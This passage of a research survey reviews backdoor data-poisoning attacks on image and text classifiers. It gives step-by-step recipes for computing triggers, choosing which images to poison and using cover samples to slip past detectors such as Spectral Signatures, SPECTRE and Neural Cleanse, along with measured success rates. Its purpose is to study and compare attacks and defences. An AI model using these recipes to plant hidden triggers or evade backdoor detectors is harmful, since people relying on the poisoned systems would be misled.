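For BadNets, one bright pixel worked as well as nine, but making the nine pixels faint lowered the attack success rate by 22 points. On the larger ImageNet pictures, a faint patch of 49 pixels did no better than chance. The single-pixel attacks were allowed to lower clean accuracy by up to five points, compared with three in the tests of patch size, which makes their results look slightly better.

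The two studies probably disagree about trigger size because they retrained different amounts of the network. If the victim retrains every layer, the network can develop a filter for one pixel, as the first BadNets networks did on handwritten digits. If most layers are frozen, the trigger has to be large or bright enough to affect features the network has already learned. Abad, Xu and colleagues saw this in AlexNet, an older network, where the ASR was nearly zero until they unfroze more layers. They too conclude that backdoors are easier to implant when the victim trains from scratch.

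Pang and colleagues also scattered the nine faint pixels at random instead of arranging them in a square, which raised BadNets' ASR from 72.4% to 97.6%. BadNets doesn't search for its pattern, so the gain can't come from having more patterns to search through, as they suggest. Perhaps the model detects isolated pixels more easily because each one contrasts with its neighbours on every side.

Truong and colleagues found that the best trigger depends on the dataset. On a ResNet-50 network with a poison rate of 10%, faint stripes succeeded on 90% of CIFAR-10 images but only 24% of flower images, while a black square succeeded on 74% of CIFAR-10 images and 75% of flower images. On another network, the stripes still worked very well on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 2%, or about 60 images. A square whose position varied needed by far the most poisoned images.

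Which images carried the trigger also mattered. With the number of poisoned images fixed, the stripes succeeded on 97% of CIFAR-10 images when the poisoned images came from all the other classes, and 58% when they came from only one. The other networks and the flowers showed the same pattern. The test images apparently came from all the non-target classes in both cases, so the single-class attack was also tested on classes that the network had never seen with the trigger. An attacker who only wants to relabel one class may not need to poison images from several.

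### Computing a trigger from the network

Like the faint patterns of Liao, Zhong and colleagues, the Trojaning patch suits the network in advance and so leaves the training less to do. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, computed it from a finished network and none of its training data:

1. Choose the shape and place of the trigger, such as a small Apple logo.
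2. Pick one or a few units in a middle layer that the pixels inside the logo can easily influence.
3. Adjust those pixels, step by step, to make the chosen units as active as possible. In one illustration, colouring the logo raises a unit's output from 0.1 to 10.
4. Make substitute training data. For each label, start from an average of unrelated pictures and adjust it until the network gives that label with high confidence. The result rarely looks like the real thing.
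5. Make a copy of each substitute picture with the trigger and the target label. Retrain the layers after the chosen units on both versions.

The retraining only has to connect a few very active units to the target label. Liu and colleagues explain that an arbitrary logo has a small, even effect on most units, so the training would have to enlarge many weights, which would disturb the network's normal answers. They also tried computing pixels that raise the target label's score without going through middle units, but that worked poorly.

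"Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks" tested its attack on five networks, four for recognising faces, speech, age and sentence attitude, and one for steering a car. On average, the trigger worked on 96.58% of the original test data, and errors on normal inputs rose by 2.35 percentage points. The attack took minutes to hours, whereas training such networks from scratch could take weeks.

Trojaning reduces the amount of training needed but not the number of poisoned samples, since half the pictures in the retraining set carry the trigger. It isn't a data-only attack, because the attacker also needs all the network's weights and must get the victim to use the altered version. Still, Pang and colleagues found that a computed patch is easier to implant. On CIFAR-10, it beat BadNets by 19 points when the patch was faint and by about 5 at full strength.

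The computed patch transfers less well than the BadNets patch. When Pang and colleagues prepared the attacks on ImageNet and applied them to CIFAR-10, BadNets still succeeded on 77.0% of triggered images, Trojaning on 26.9%, and an attack that computes the trigger and the network together on 14.3%. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, every attack stayed below 10%. They suggest that a trigger fitted to one network and dataset can overfit them.

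### Positive triggers

A data-only attacker can compute the trigger on a network of their own. Huang and Wong (2025), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, call a trigger *positive* if it moves an honest network's answer towards the target label, *negative* if it moves the answer away, and *neutral* if it does neither. A BadNets patch is neutral. Their attack works as follows:

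1. Train a network on the clean training set.
2. Take an image to be poisoned and choose a wrong label for it at random.
3. Change every pixel by a small step in the direction that lowers the network's loss for that label.
4. Trim the total change to at most 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 levels, and repeat from step 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Replace the original in the training set with the altered image and the wrong label.

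After the victim has trained on this data, the attacker can choose any image and any target label, and compute a trigger for the pair on their own network. The generator in *Marksman Backdoor* offers the same choice, but its attacker has to control the training. Here is how positive triggers compare with ordinary patches, one patch per label, when 1% of the training set is poisoned:

| Dataset | Labels | Average number of poisoned images per label | Patches, ASR (%) | Positive triggers, ASR (%) |
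|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 94.71 | 98.53 |
| German road signs | 43 | 9 | 23.60 | 85.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 5 | 0.23 | 22.23 |

The paper's text gives slightly different values for some of these figures, and 84.38% for patches on CIFAR-10. As the number of images per label shrinks, patches stop working much sooner than positive triggers. On photographs of house numbers, which have only ten labels, patches did better than positive triggers, at 99.32% against 93.13%. On Tiny ImageNet, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% increased the ASR of positive triggers by 51 points and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Marksman's triggers succeeded on less than 1% of CIFAR-10 images when the attacker could only supply data.

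A positive trigger is an adversarial change to the input that the attacker also uses to poison the training set, so some of its success might not come from the poisoning. Huang and Wong report that such changes seldom fool an unpoisoned network when the attacker has computed them on a different network.

The attacker needs the clean training set but apparently doesn't need to use the same type of network as the victim. Huang and Wong tried every pairing of four network types on CIFAR-10, and the ASR ranged from 87.32% to 99.15%. Triggers computed on ResNet18 reached at least 93.52% on all four. All four types were convolutional, so the test doesn't show how well the triggers transfer to transformers.

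Computed triggers also help against diffusion models, which turn noise into images. *TooBad* (2026) reached an ASR of 68.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.2% and 93% at 1%. The older attacks it tested scored 0% at every rate up to 1%.

### Choosing which images to poison

Most attackers choose at random which images to poison. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* that some poisoned images contribute much more to the backdoor than others. They counted *forgetting events*, in which the network gives a poisoned image the target label at one point in training and a different label at the next. In a CIFAR-10 training set poisoned with Blend, 66.1% of the poisoned images had no forgetting events, 17.0% had one, and the rest had at least two.

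They then removed poisoned images in order, starting with those the network had forgotten least often. Removing the first 40% hardly changed the ASR. Once more than 60% were gone and the removals reached images that the network had forgotten, the ASR fell quickly. Removing images at random lowered the ASR from the start. Earlier research on ordinary classification found that hard, often forgotten examples most influence a network's decision boundary, and the same seems to hold for poisoned examples.

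The obvious shortcut would be to poison thousands of images, train once, and keep the most forgotten. This doesn't work well, because with more poison the network learns the trigger so quickly that it forgets few of the extra images. Xia and colleagues instead kept the pool small and replaced part of it repeatedly:

1. Choose a random pool of images to poison, as many as the final attack will use.
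2. Train a network from scratch on the clean data and the pool, and count how often it forgets each poisoned image.
3. Discard the half of the pool that it forgot least often.
4. Fill the gap with new images, chosen at random from the whole training set.
5. Repeat from step 2, ten times in all.

With 500 poisoned images added to CIFAR-10, this loop reached an ASR of 92.1%. A version that discarded the whole pool every time, making the final selection random, reached 87.6%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 97.7% and 94.1%. A random pool would need roughly 700 images to match the loop's ASR with 500.

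The loop saved 25% to 53% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 26% to 32% on ten ImageNet classes when the attacker knew the victim's network and training settings. When the victim used other networks and settings, the savings were 14% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and 9% to 49% on ImageNet. The comparison with random selection was fair because each run of the loop trains ten networks, and random selection got 30 attempts for every three runs. A follow-up paper, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023), links the useful images to low curvature, where the loss bends only slightly around them.

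Selection doesn't change the trigger, so an attacker can combine it with other improvements. But the attacker needs the training set, both to choose candidates from and to train the ten networks.

### Attackers without the victim's data

A victim who collects pictures from many sources may take only a few of them from the attacker. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, study three limits on the attacker, who may have only a small number of images, images from only some of the classes, or images from a different source than the rest of the training set. BadNets and Blend both got weaker under each limit, and Blend weakened the most. Chen, Liu and colleagues had already assumed in 2017 that the attacker knew neither the data nor the network, so the paper is too sweeping when it says that earlier attacks assumed full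 access to the training data.

Li, Sun and colleagues blame *entanglement*, meaning that the network learns to predict the target label from a poisoned image's ordinary content as well as from the trigger. If all the poisoned images show cars, it partly learns that a car with the trigger means the target label, so the trigger works less well on a frog. This would also explain why Truong and colleagues got better results with poisoned images from many classes.

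The remedies replace a network trained on the victim's data with CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions. One weakens the ordinary content of the poisoned images. The attacker gives CLIP the caption "a photo of a ..." for every class, then adds noise of at most 8 brightness levels to the image until CLIP scores all the captions as equally good matches. This leaves the trigger as the only useful clue in the picture, at least by CLIP's scores.

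The other two remedies strengthen the trigger. In the first, the attacker computes a universal perturbation that pushes CLIP's answer towards the target label. In the second, the attacker looks for a single pattern δ that makes different pictures look alike to CLIP. Let q and p be CLIP's features for two different pictures with δ added, and c its features for the first picture without δ. The program minimises

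−cos(q, p) / cos(q, c),

where cos measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction. The loss is low when the two triggered pictures resemble each other and the first one no longer resembles its original. This pattern doesn't depend on the target label, so the attacker can reuse it.

On CIFAR-100, with a limited number of images and a VGG-16 network, the attack success rate was 87.8% for BadNets and 82.5% for Blend. The universal perturbation reached 98.4% and the contrastive pattern 98.8%. None of the methods noticeably changed benign accuracy.

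Weakening the ordinary content helped most in the hardest case, where the attacker had only images of the target class and left their labels correct. It raised ASR by a relative 187% for BadNets and 229% for the contrastive pattern. Since ASR cannot exceed 100%, their starting rates must have been below 35% and 31%, respectively. With images from a different source, the extra noise made the two CLIP-based triggers slightly less effective on one network.

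### Comparing the budgets

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which several of these results can stand side by side:

| Attack | Poisoned images | Share of training set | Share of target class | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, side 4% of the image, GoogLeNet | 250 | 0.5% | about 5% | almost 90 |
| Blend, random images | 500 | 1% | about 9% | 87.6 |
| Blend, selected images | 500 | 1% | about 9% | 92.1 |
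| Positive triggers | 500, over ten labels | 1% | about 1% | 98.5 |

The two Blend rows can be fairly compared because they differ only in the choice of images. The other rows also differ in the network, trigger strength and how much of the network the victim retrained. Tajalli and colleagues got an ASR of 100% from plain BadNets with only 150 images, so the order of the rows is weak evidence of which trigger is best.

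Comparisons across datasets are even weaker. Chen, Liu and colleagues needed only 57 images of faces with glasses pasted on. These were about 0.01% of their training set, but they would make up a tenth of the set's pictures of an average person.

It also matters who runs the training. Pang and colleagues compared ways of mixing in the same small proportion of triggered images. BadNets reached 72.4% when the attacker put some into every batch (the small group of images that the program processes at once), but 59.3% when they were shuffled into the dataset, as they would be for an attacker who controls only the data.

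Poisoning rates that work on small classifiers may not be enough for larger systems. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) poisoned the data for fine-tuning LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the ASR was 98.8% for BadNets, 92.6% for Blend and 37.1% for ISSBA, the attack that hides a string in each image. At 0.1%, it was zero for all three. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), the image triggers that did poorly on a version of LLaVA at 1% all worked reliably at about 5%.

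## Can cover samples and other labelling rules hide the backdoor inside the model?

Detectors such as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures search the network's internal features, one label at a time, for a group of images that stands apart from the rest. Hiding the trigger or using less poison doesn't determine where the poisoned images fall among those features. Some attackers try to keep the poisoned images from standing apart by changing which triggered images receive the target label.

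### Why an invisible trigger can still stand out

A network with an ordinary backdoor responds to the trigger almost regardless of what else is in the picture. *Demon in the Variant* poisoned about 0.5% of a training set by putting a small square on 200 German road signs from one class and giving them the target label. No other class carried the square in training, yet the network gave the target label to 54.6% of triggered signs across all classes. It also gave that label to 98.7% of random pictures that carried the square but belonged to none of the classes.

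Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why the poisoned images form a separate cluster. The first, from Tran and colleagues, is that the wrong label makes the network amplify the trigger's signal until it overrides the rest of the image. The second is that the network learns the backdoor as a separate task from recognising ordinary images, so nothing makes the poisoned and clean images share features.

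Neither explanation depends on whether people can see the trigger. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that invisible triggers can be even more noticeable in the features than visible ones. They suspect that a trigger that changes the pixels less has to affect the features more to work.

Measurements by Qi and colleagues support this only in part. They used the *silhouette score*, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. With 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the score was 0.26 for Blend, 0.39 for ISSBA, 0.44 for the input-aware attack and 0.47 for BadNets. The white square used by BadNets was the easiest to separate, but Blend, an older and fairly visible attack, was better hidden in the features than the two later attacks with sample-specific triggers.

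### A trigger that works on one class

*Demon in the Variant* introduced the targeted contamination attack (TaCT), which makes the network's prediction depend on the rest of the image as well as the trigger. The attacker chooses a source class and gives the target label only to triggered images of that class. Triggered images of other classes keep their correct labels and serve as cover samples.

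Suppose a dataset has four classes, the source class is "frog", the target label is "truck", and the trigger is a white square:

| Picture | Label without the square | Label with the square | Use of the triggered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Frog | Truck | Poisoned sample |
| Cat | Cat | Cat | Cover sample |
| Dog | Dog | Dog | Cover sample |
| Truck | Truck | Truck | None |

Only the triggered frogs get a wrong label. The square alone no longer predicts "truck", so the network has to detect both the square and a frog. WaNet's noise mode also uses cover samples, but with a slightly wrong trigger instead of the real trigger that TaCT puts on classes other than frog.

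The attack needs few cover samples. On road signs, when poisoned images made up 2% of the training set and cover samples 0.1%, the attack success rate (ASR) on the source class was 97.0%, but the network also gave the target label to 12.1% of triggered signs from other classes. With 1% cover samples, that figure fell to 4.7% and the ASR was 98.0%.

A backdoor limited to one class is less flexible, but may be all the attacker needs. In the paper's example, a face-recognition system mistakes a dishonest system administrator for the chief executive when the administrator carries the trigger. The trigger has no effect when other people carry it.

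TaCT defeated the detectors that rely on a trigger working on any image. The table shows how many clean road-sign labels or images each detector flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

| Detector | What it flags | Ordinary backdoor (%) | TaCT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Labels | 9.4 | 95.3 |
| Activation Clustering | Labels | 0 | 77.5 |
| STRIP | Images | 1.8 | 75.4 |
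| SentiNet | Images | 0.1 | 82.6 |
| SCAn | Labels | 0 | 0.15 |

SCAn comes from the same paper as TaCT. It assumes that images of every class vary in similar ways, such as in lighting and angle, and estimates this variation from a small clean dataset. Using that estimate, it tests whether one group or two better fits the images under each label. This can separate groups that overlap when a detector looks at only one label.

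In later tests, how well TaCT evaded detection seemed to depend heavily on the dataset and the amount of poison. Qi and colleagues found that SCAn removed all 150 poisoned images from CIFAR-10, as did SPECTRE, a refinement of Spectral Signatures. On road signs with 0.3% poison, neither detector removed any poisoned images, while the older Spectral Signatures removed 97.5%.

### Different triggers for poisoned and cover samples

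If poisoned and cover samples carry the same trigger, they train the network to respond to it in conflicting ways. The network may then miss some triggered images of the source class and give the target label to some from other classes. *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reduced both errors by varying the trigger's strength. It put a faint square on the poisoned samples and an opaque one on the cover samples, then used the opaque square at test time.

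In the four-class example, the network learns to label a frog with even a faint square as a truck, but to still label a cat with an opaque square as a cat. A test frog with an opaque square therefore carries a stronger trigger than is needed for the truck label. This version is a data-only attack.

Another version takes its trigger from the target class. The attacker finds the parts of ten target-class pictures that most influence a network's answer and mixes them into the poisoned and cover samples. The trigger is therefore made of features that the network already associates with the target label. But the mixed pictures blur the boundary between the classes, so the attacker adds a term to the loss that draws images with the same label together. Because the attacker has to change the loss, this is a training-control attack. A third version, which combines the two ideas, is also a training-control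 attack.

These are the results on CIFAR-10. The detection rates are for SCAn and for a version of Neural Cleanse that searches every pair of source and target labels.

| Trigger | Source class, ASR (%) | Other classes given the target label (%) | Neural Cleanse detection (%) | SCAn detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same square on all | 92.84 | 13.7 | 41 | 64 |
| Faint and opaque squares | 95.28 | 1.5 | 22 | 35 |
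| Target-class features | 93.46 | 2.7 | 0 | 3 |
| Both ideas combined | 96.33 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

Varying the strength worked best for keeping the trigger from affecting other classes, and the target-class features helped most in evading detection. But SCAn found only 64% of the poisoned datasets even when all the samples carried the same square. SCAn did much better against TaCT in the paper that introduced SCAn, so the low detection rates may partly reflect its settings in these tests.

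### Cover samples from every class

The attacks by Qi and colleagues have no source class. The attacker adds a trigger to images from all classes, gives a random subset the target label, and leaves the rest correctly labelled. One triggered frog may be labelled "truck" and another "frog", so no simple rule based on the trigger or the class fits all the labels. To fit them, the network has to combine the trigger with other details of each picture, which should mix the poisoned images' features with those of ordinary ones.

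These cover samples also weaken the backdoor, since the trigger now often appears with the correct label. Qi and colleagues compensate by using only part of the trigger in training and all of it at test time. Their first attack, Adap-Blend, works as follows:

1. Divide the Hello Kitty picture used by Blend into a grid of 16 pieces.
2. For each image to be altered, choose eight pieces at random and blend them in at a strength of 0.15.
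3. Give half of these images the target label. The other half are cover samples.
4. At test time, blend in all 16 pieces at a strength of 0.2.

If each piece counts in proportion to its strength, a training image carries 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 units of trigger and a test image carries 16 × 0.2 = 3.2, about 2.7 times as much. Only about half of the training images with the trigger have the target label, but the larger amount at test time is usually enough to make the network predict that label. Because the pieces are chosen at random, the poisoned images also differ from one another, so they are less likely to form a tight cluster.

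Adap-Patch uses four different patches instead. Each altered training image gets one partly transparent patch, and there are two cover samples for every poisoned sample. At test time, the attacker applies two opaque patches together. Both attacks are data-only.

Qi and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, not counting the cover samples. The middle columns show the share of poisoned images that each detector removed. The last column shows the ASR after retraining on the images that SPECTRE left.

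| Attack | ASR, no defence (%) | Spectral Signatures (%) | Activation Clustering (%) | SCAn (%) | SPECTRE (%) | ASR after SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Blend | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.8 |

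The SPECTRE results are the most informative, because this defence removed nearly all the poisoned samples from the older attacks and almost none from the new ones. The silhouette scores fell to 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch but stayed above zero, so the poisoned and clean samples still did not overlap completely.

Both parts of the method are necessary. Without cover samples, Adap-Blend's ASR was 89.0%, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. With cover samples but the same full trigger in training and at test time, the ASR fell to 52.1% and SPECTRE still removed 28.0%. Adding more cover samples hides the attack better but weakens it. With 200 cover samples, SPECTRE removed nothing and the ASR was 74.1%, but with 450 the ASR was 56.5%.

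The attacks also work best when few images are poisoned. With 1,000 poisoned images, they became much easier to detect, presumably because the trigger then appears often enough for the network to learn a strong signal for it anyway. They were weaker on road signs, where Adap-Patch had an ASR of 63.1% and Spectral Signatures removed 74.4% of its poisoned images. In later tests by Tajalli and colleagues, Adap-Patch reached an ASR of 92.2% on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3% but stayed below 3% on three other datasets.

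Mixing the features does not hide the trigger from other kinds of detector. Adap-Patch's two opaque patches are still a small pattern that works on any image, so repairing the model with Neural Cleanse cut the attack's ASR to 2.2%, and STRIP caught 99.9% of its test images. The attacker can use fainter patches at test time, but in one test with them, STRIP still caught 35% of the images and the ASR fell to 59.7%.

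*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that every defence needs an assumption about the data or the attack, because detection isn't well defined without one. Qi and colleagues designed their attacks to break one such assumption, that clean and poisoned features are separable. A defence based on a different assumption may still work.

### One trigger, several target labels

An attacker can also make the trigger's effect depend on the class of the picture. In the all-to-all attack from the original BadNets experiments, each class's target label is the next class. With the four classes above, a triggered frog is labelled as a cat, a cat as a dog, a dog as a truck, and a truck as a frog. A *many-target* attack divides the classes into a smaller number of groups, each with its own target label, and uses the same trigger for every group.

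Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends images of every class to one label. In the four-class example, the square sends only one class to each label, so the search doesn't find a small pattern for any label.

The poison is also more spread out. If an attacker spreads 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images evenly over ten labels, they make up 5% of the images under each label, compared with about a third of the images under a single target label if they all get that label.

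Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, measured how well defences work against this, using a white square as the trigger on CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 5%. The last three columns give the ASR after each defence.

| Target labels | No defence (%) | Anti-Backdoor Learning (%) | Neural Cleanse (%) | Fine-pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
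| 1 | 97.4 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 79.0 | 86.4 | 5.8 |

Two target labels were enough to defeat all three of these defences, although fine-pruning worked again with ten. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on the network learning the backdoor faster than the ordinary task, which no longer happens if the network has to recognise the class before it can choose the target label. But Anti-Backdoor Learning still cut the ASR to below 4% when the poisoning rate was only 0.2%, however many target labels there were.

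This extra work also makes the attack less successful. The network has to recognise the original class correctly to label a frog as a cat and a cat as a dog, and it has fewer poisoned examples of each change to learn from. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the ASR was 87.8% with one target label, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

Earlier attackers chose target labels at random or used the next class on the list. Wang and colleagues instead choose a mapping that is easier to learn:

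1. Train a network on the dataset and average its features over the images of each class.
2. Use k-means to put classes with similar averages in the same group.
3. Measure the distance from each group to each possible target label, adding up the distances for all the classes in the group.
4. Assign target labels so that the total distance is as large as possible.

Cats and dogs might form one group, since the network doesn't have to tell them apart to choose the target label. "Truck" would be a better target for them than "bird", because a bird's features are closer to theirs and would interfere with the new rule.

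Averaged over several poisoning rates, this raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 by 5.2 percentage points with two target labels, 9.2 with five and 5.8 with ten. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 25.8 points with ten target labels, 17.5 with 50 and 5.7 with 100. The gain is smallest with 100, probably because every class is then its own group and only the choice of targets can help.

On Tiny ImageNet, neither the old nor the new mapping worked at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. In tests with defences, the new mapping did better than the old one in 58 of 72 settings, and half of the exceptions were at the lowest poisoning rate. The attacker only needs to alter the training data, and choosing the mapping with a different type of network from the victim's made little difference. But the attacker can no longer choose freely which label each class receives.

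Using a separate trigger for each target label is less promising. In *Demon in the Variant*, when more than half of the ImageNet classes were target labels, each with its own trigger, benign accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and the ASR fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

### Matching features through the loss

An attacker who controls training can pull the features together directly. Xu and colleagues class such methods with the attacks in which the victim receives a finished model. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, give an example. Their program minimises

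classification loss + α × ‖f − f̄‖² + β × (number of changed pixels),

where f holds the features of a triggered image and f̄ is the average for clean images of the target class. The constants α and β set the weight of each term. Suppose a triggered frog has features (2, 0) and the average truck has (5, 4). The middle term is then 3² + 4² = 25 before weighting, and the program reduces it by changing both the network and the trigger until the frog's features are close to those of a truck. It recalculates the average as the network changes.

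A second network generates the trigger by setting the probability of raising or lowering each pixel value by one brightness level. On road signs, the finished trigger changed about 0.7% of the pixel values. The ASR was 99.87%, and benign accuracy was 97.61%, compared with 98.06% without the attack. A trigger this faint probably wouldn't survive strong image compression.

This attack requires control over training, because the victim's own training program would not include the feature-matching term in its loss. A victim who receives only the finished model usually can't inspect the poisoned training set, so clustering detectors are less relevant. Feature matching is more useful against defences that examine the model itself, such as fine-pruning. Even then, the term only pulls the features of triggered images towards an average, and the Beatrix detector checks for differences that an average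 doesn't capture.

### Poisoned samples near the class boundaries

In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) exploit the sparse regions between classes. Most of a network's training images lie in dense clusters, one for each class, with few near the boundaries. A few relabelled images near a boundary can therefore move it without affecting many clean images.

For two classes with average features μ₁ and μ₂, the paper defines the boundary region as all feature vectors z for which

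|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ ε.

The expression is zero when z is equally far from both averages, and ε sets the width of the region. The attack, called Eminence, moves triggered images into such regions:

1. Start with a random pattern and blend it into images from many classes, using the same formula as Blend.
2. Run the blended images through a substitute network, and adjust the pattern to bring their features closer together. Because the images come from many classes, the pattern shouldn't favour any one of them, so the features should gather between the classes.
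3. Add a few images with the finished pattern to the victim's training set and give them the target label. (A clean-label version keeps their correct labels.)
4. At test time, blend the same pattern into any image.

The victim's network then only has to assign one sparsely populated region to the target label. As in the attack with positive triggers, the pattern leaves the network much less to learn.

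With five CIFAR-10 images (0.01%) poisoned, the poison-label version had an ASR of 99.4% on ResNet-18 when the attacker knew the network type and had similar data. The ASR was 99.9% without that knowledge, and benign accuracy fell by one percentage point. Transformers were harder to attack without that knowledge, with ASRs of 92.4% to 96.6%. The ASR also rose with the pattern's strength, from modest at a blend ratio of 0.05 to close to 100% at 0.2, the ratio that Blend normally uses.

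Feng and colleagues also derive a formula in which the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the attacker adds poisoned images, while the loss of benign accuracy grows only in proportion to their number. The proof assumes that the loss is convex, with a single lowest point, and that each poisoned image has an independent effect. Neither assumption holds for real neural networks, so the formula is more useful for explaining why the attack might work than for predicting how well it works.

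The results on Tiny ImageNet don't fit the formula well. The poison-label attack on convolutional networks reached an ASR of at least 99.7%, but the networks' benign accuracy fell by 2.2 to 7.6 points. A poisoning rate of 0.01% is only about ten images in 100,000. Such a large loss from so few poisoned images suggests that something else in the training also differed.

The paper also overstates its advantage over older attacks. It lists 7% as the lowest poisoning rate at which BadNets and Blend reach an ASR of 90%, which would make Eminence 700 times as efficient. But in tests by Qi and colleagues and by Tajalli and colleagues, both attacks reached about 90% or more on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Compared with that rate, Eminence needs roughly a thirtieth as much poisoned data.

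Its triggered images were hard to detect at test time, and Beatrix typically caught fewer than 10% of them. SCALE-UP, a detector that checks whether a prediction stays the same when pixel values are multiplied, caught more. The ASR was still above 85% after Anti-Backdoor Learning and two methods that retrain the finished network.

None of these tests used a clustering detector, although the attack deliberately gathers triggered images into a compact group. The small number of poisoned images may still protect the attack from such a detector. Five images make up 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 class. At that share, the guarantee for Spectral Signatures holds only if the averages of the clean and poisoned images are about seven times as far apart as when 5% of the class is poisoned.

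## How were the same ideas carried over to text?

Most hidden triggers for images rely on many small changes to pixels, which have no equivalent in text. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but adding 0.5 to the word "movie" means nothing, as Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) point out in *BadNL*. The attacker has to change whole characters or words, and a reader can usually see the changes.

A tiny change to a sentence can alter its meaning and may even reverse it, as when one extra letter turns "not" into "knot". In BadNets, the square could go in an unimportant corner of the image, but it is harder to tell which part of a sentence is unimportant.

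The BadNets recipe carries over easily to text. Most tests use sentiment analysis, in which a model decides whether a review is positive or negative. With only two labels, ordinary mistakes inflate the attack success rate (ASR). An unpoisoned model that misclassifies 15% of negative reviews would label about 15% of them positive whether or not they contain a trigger.

### An ordinary sentence in an odd place

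Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, used a sentence that a reviewer might plausibly write, "I watched this 3D movie". It reveals nothing about whether the film was good. They inserted it at random positions in negative film reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. The training set had 10,000 reviews, and the victim's model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They also tried longer versions of the sentence:

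| Poisoned reviews | Poisoning rate (%) | 5 words, ASR (%) | 10 words, ASR (%) | 15 words, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 57.5 | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| 500 | 5 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about one percentage point of the original 84.5%. A longer trigger helped most when little of the training data was poisoned, much as a larger patch does in images.

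Inserting the trigger sentence at random often split another sentence in two, which made the poisoned reviews look strange. But the network learned to respond to the trigger anywhere in a review, so at test time the attacker could place it between two sentences, where it reads naturally.

The fixed wording is still a weakness. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), a defence paper from the same group, locates the trigger sentence's words so the defender can remove the reviews containing them.

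### Misspellings, synonyms and invisible characters

Chen, Salem and colleagues compared triggers of three sizes. Each has a simple form and at least one form meant to preserve the meaning of the text:

- **Characters:** misspell a word, or add a character that has no width and doesn't show on a screen.
- **Words:** insert a fixed word, replace a word with a rare synonym, or choose a word whose meaning lies between the original word and a secret one.
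- **Sentences:** insert a fixed sentence, or change the tense or voice of an existing one.

The main experiments added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half of the enlarged training set was poisoned. With the trigger at the end of the text, the ASR on three sets of reviews was at least 99.3% for invisible characters and 90.0% to 96.7% for synonyms.

The attacks needed far less poison on SST-5, a set of one-sentence film reviews in five classes. The simple triggers reached 100% with poisoned copies of 2% of the training texts. Invisible characters needed 3% to reach at least 90%, while a change of tense or voice needed 4% and the in-between words needed 6%.

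In a test with ten people, texts with invisible characters scored highest for keeping their original meaning. But a program can easily search for such characters. According to Chen and colleagues, the model treats a word containing an invisible character as unknown, and learns to connect unknown words with the target label. A typing error might therefore also set off the backdoor.

Results for the tense trigger show why attackers prefer rare features. Rewriting a sentence in an unusual tense ("will have been managing") worked almost perfectly. The present perfect ("has managed") is less conspicuous, but 44% of the longer film reviews already contained it. On those reviews, the ASR and clean accuracy both fell by about 10 points. On SST-5, where only 5.3% of reviews contained it, the ASR fell by 0.5 points.

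### A language model that flags odd words

Rare words also make text less fluent, and a language model can measure this. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used GPT-2, an early language model, to check each text before classifying it. (This is a different Qi from the one behind Adap-Blend.) The check relies on *perplexity*, which is low when the model finds each word easy to predict from the words before it:

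1. Calculate the perplexity p₀ of the whole text.
2. Remove each word i in turn and calculate the perplexity pᵢ of what is left.
3. Give the word a suspicion score, fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.
4. Delete every word whose score is above a threshold, and send the remaining text to the classifier.

Suppose "I really love cf this 3D movie" has a perplexity of 300, and removing "cf" lowers it to 120. The score for "cf" is 180, so the defender deletes it.

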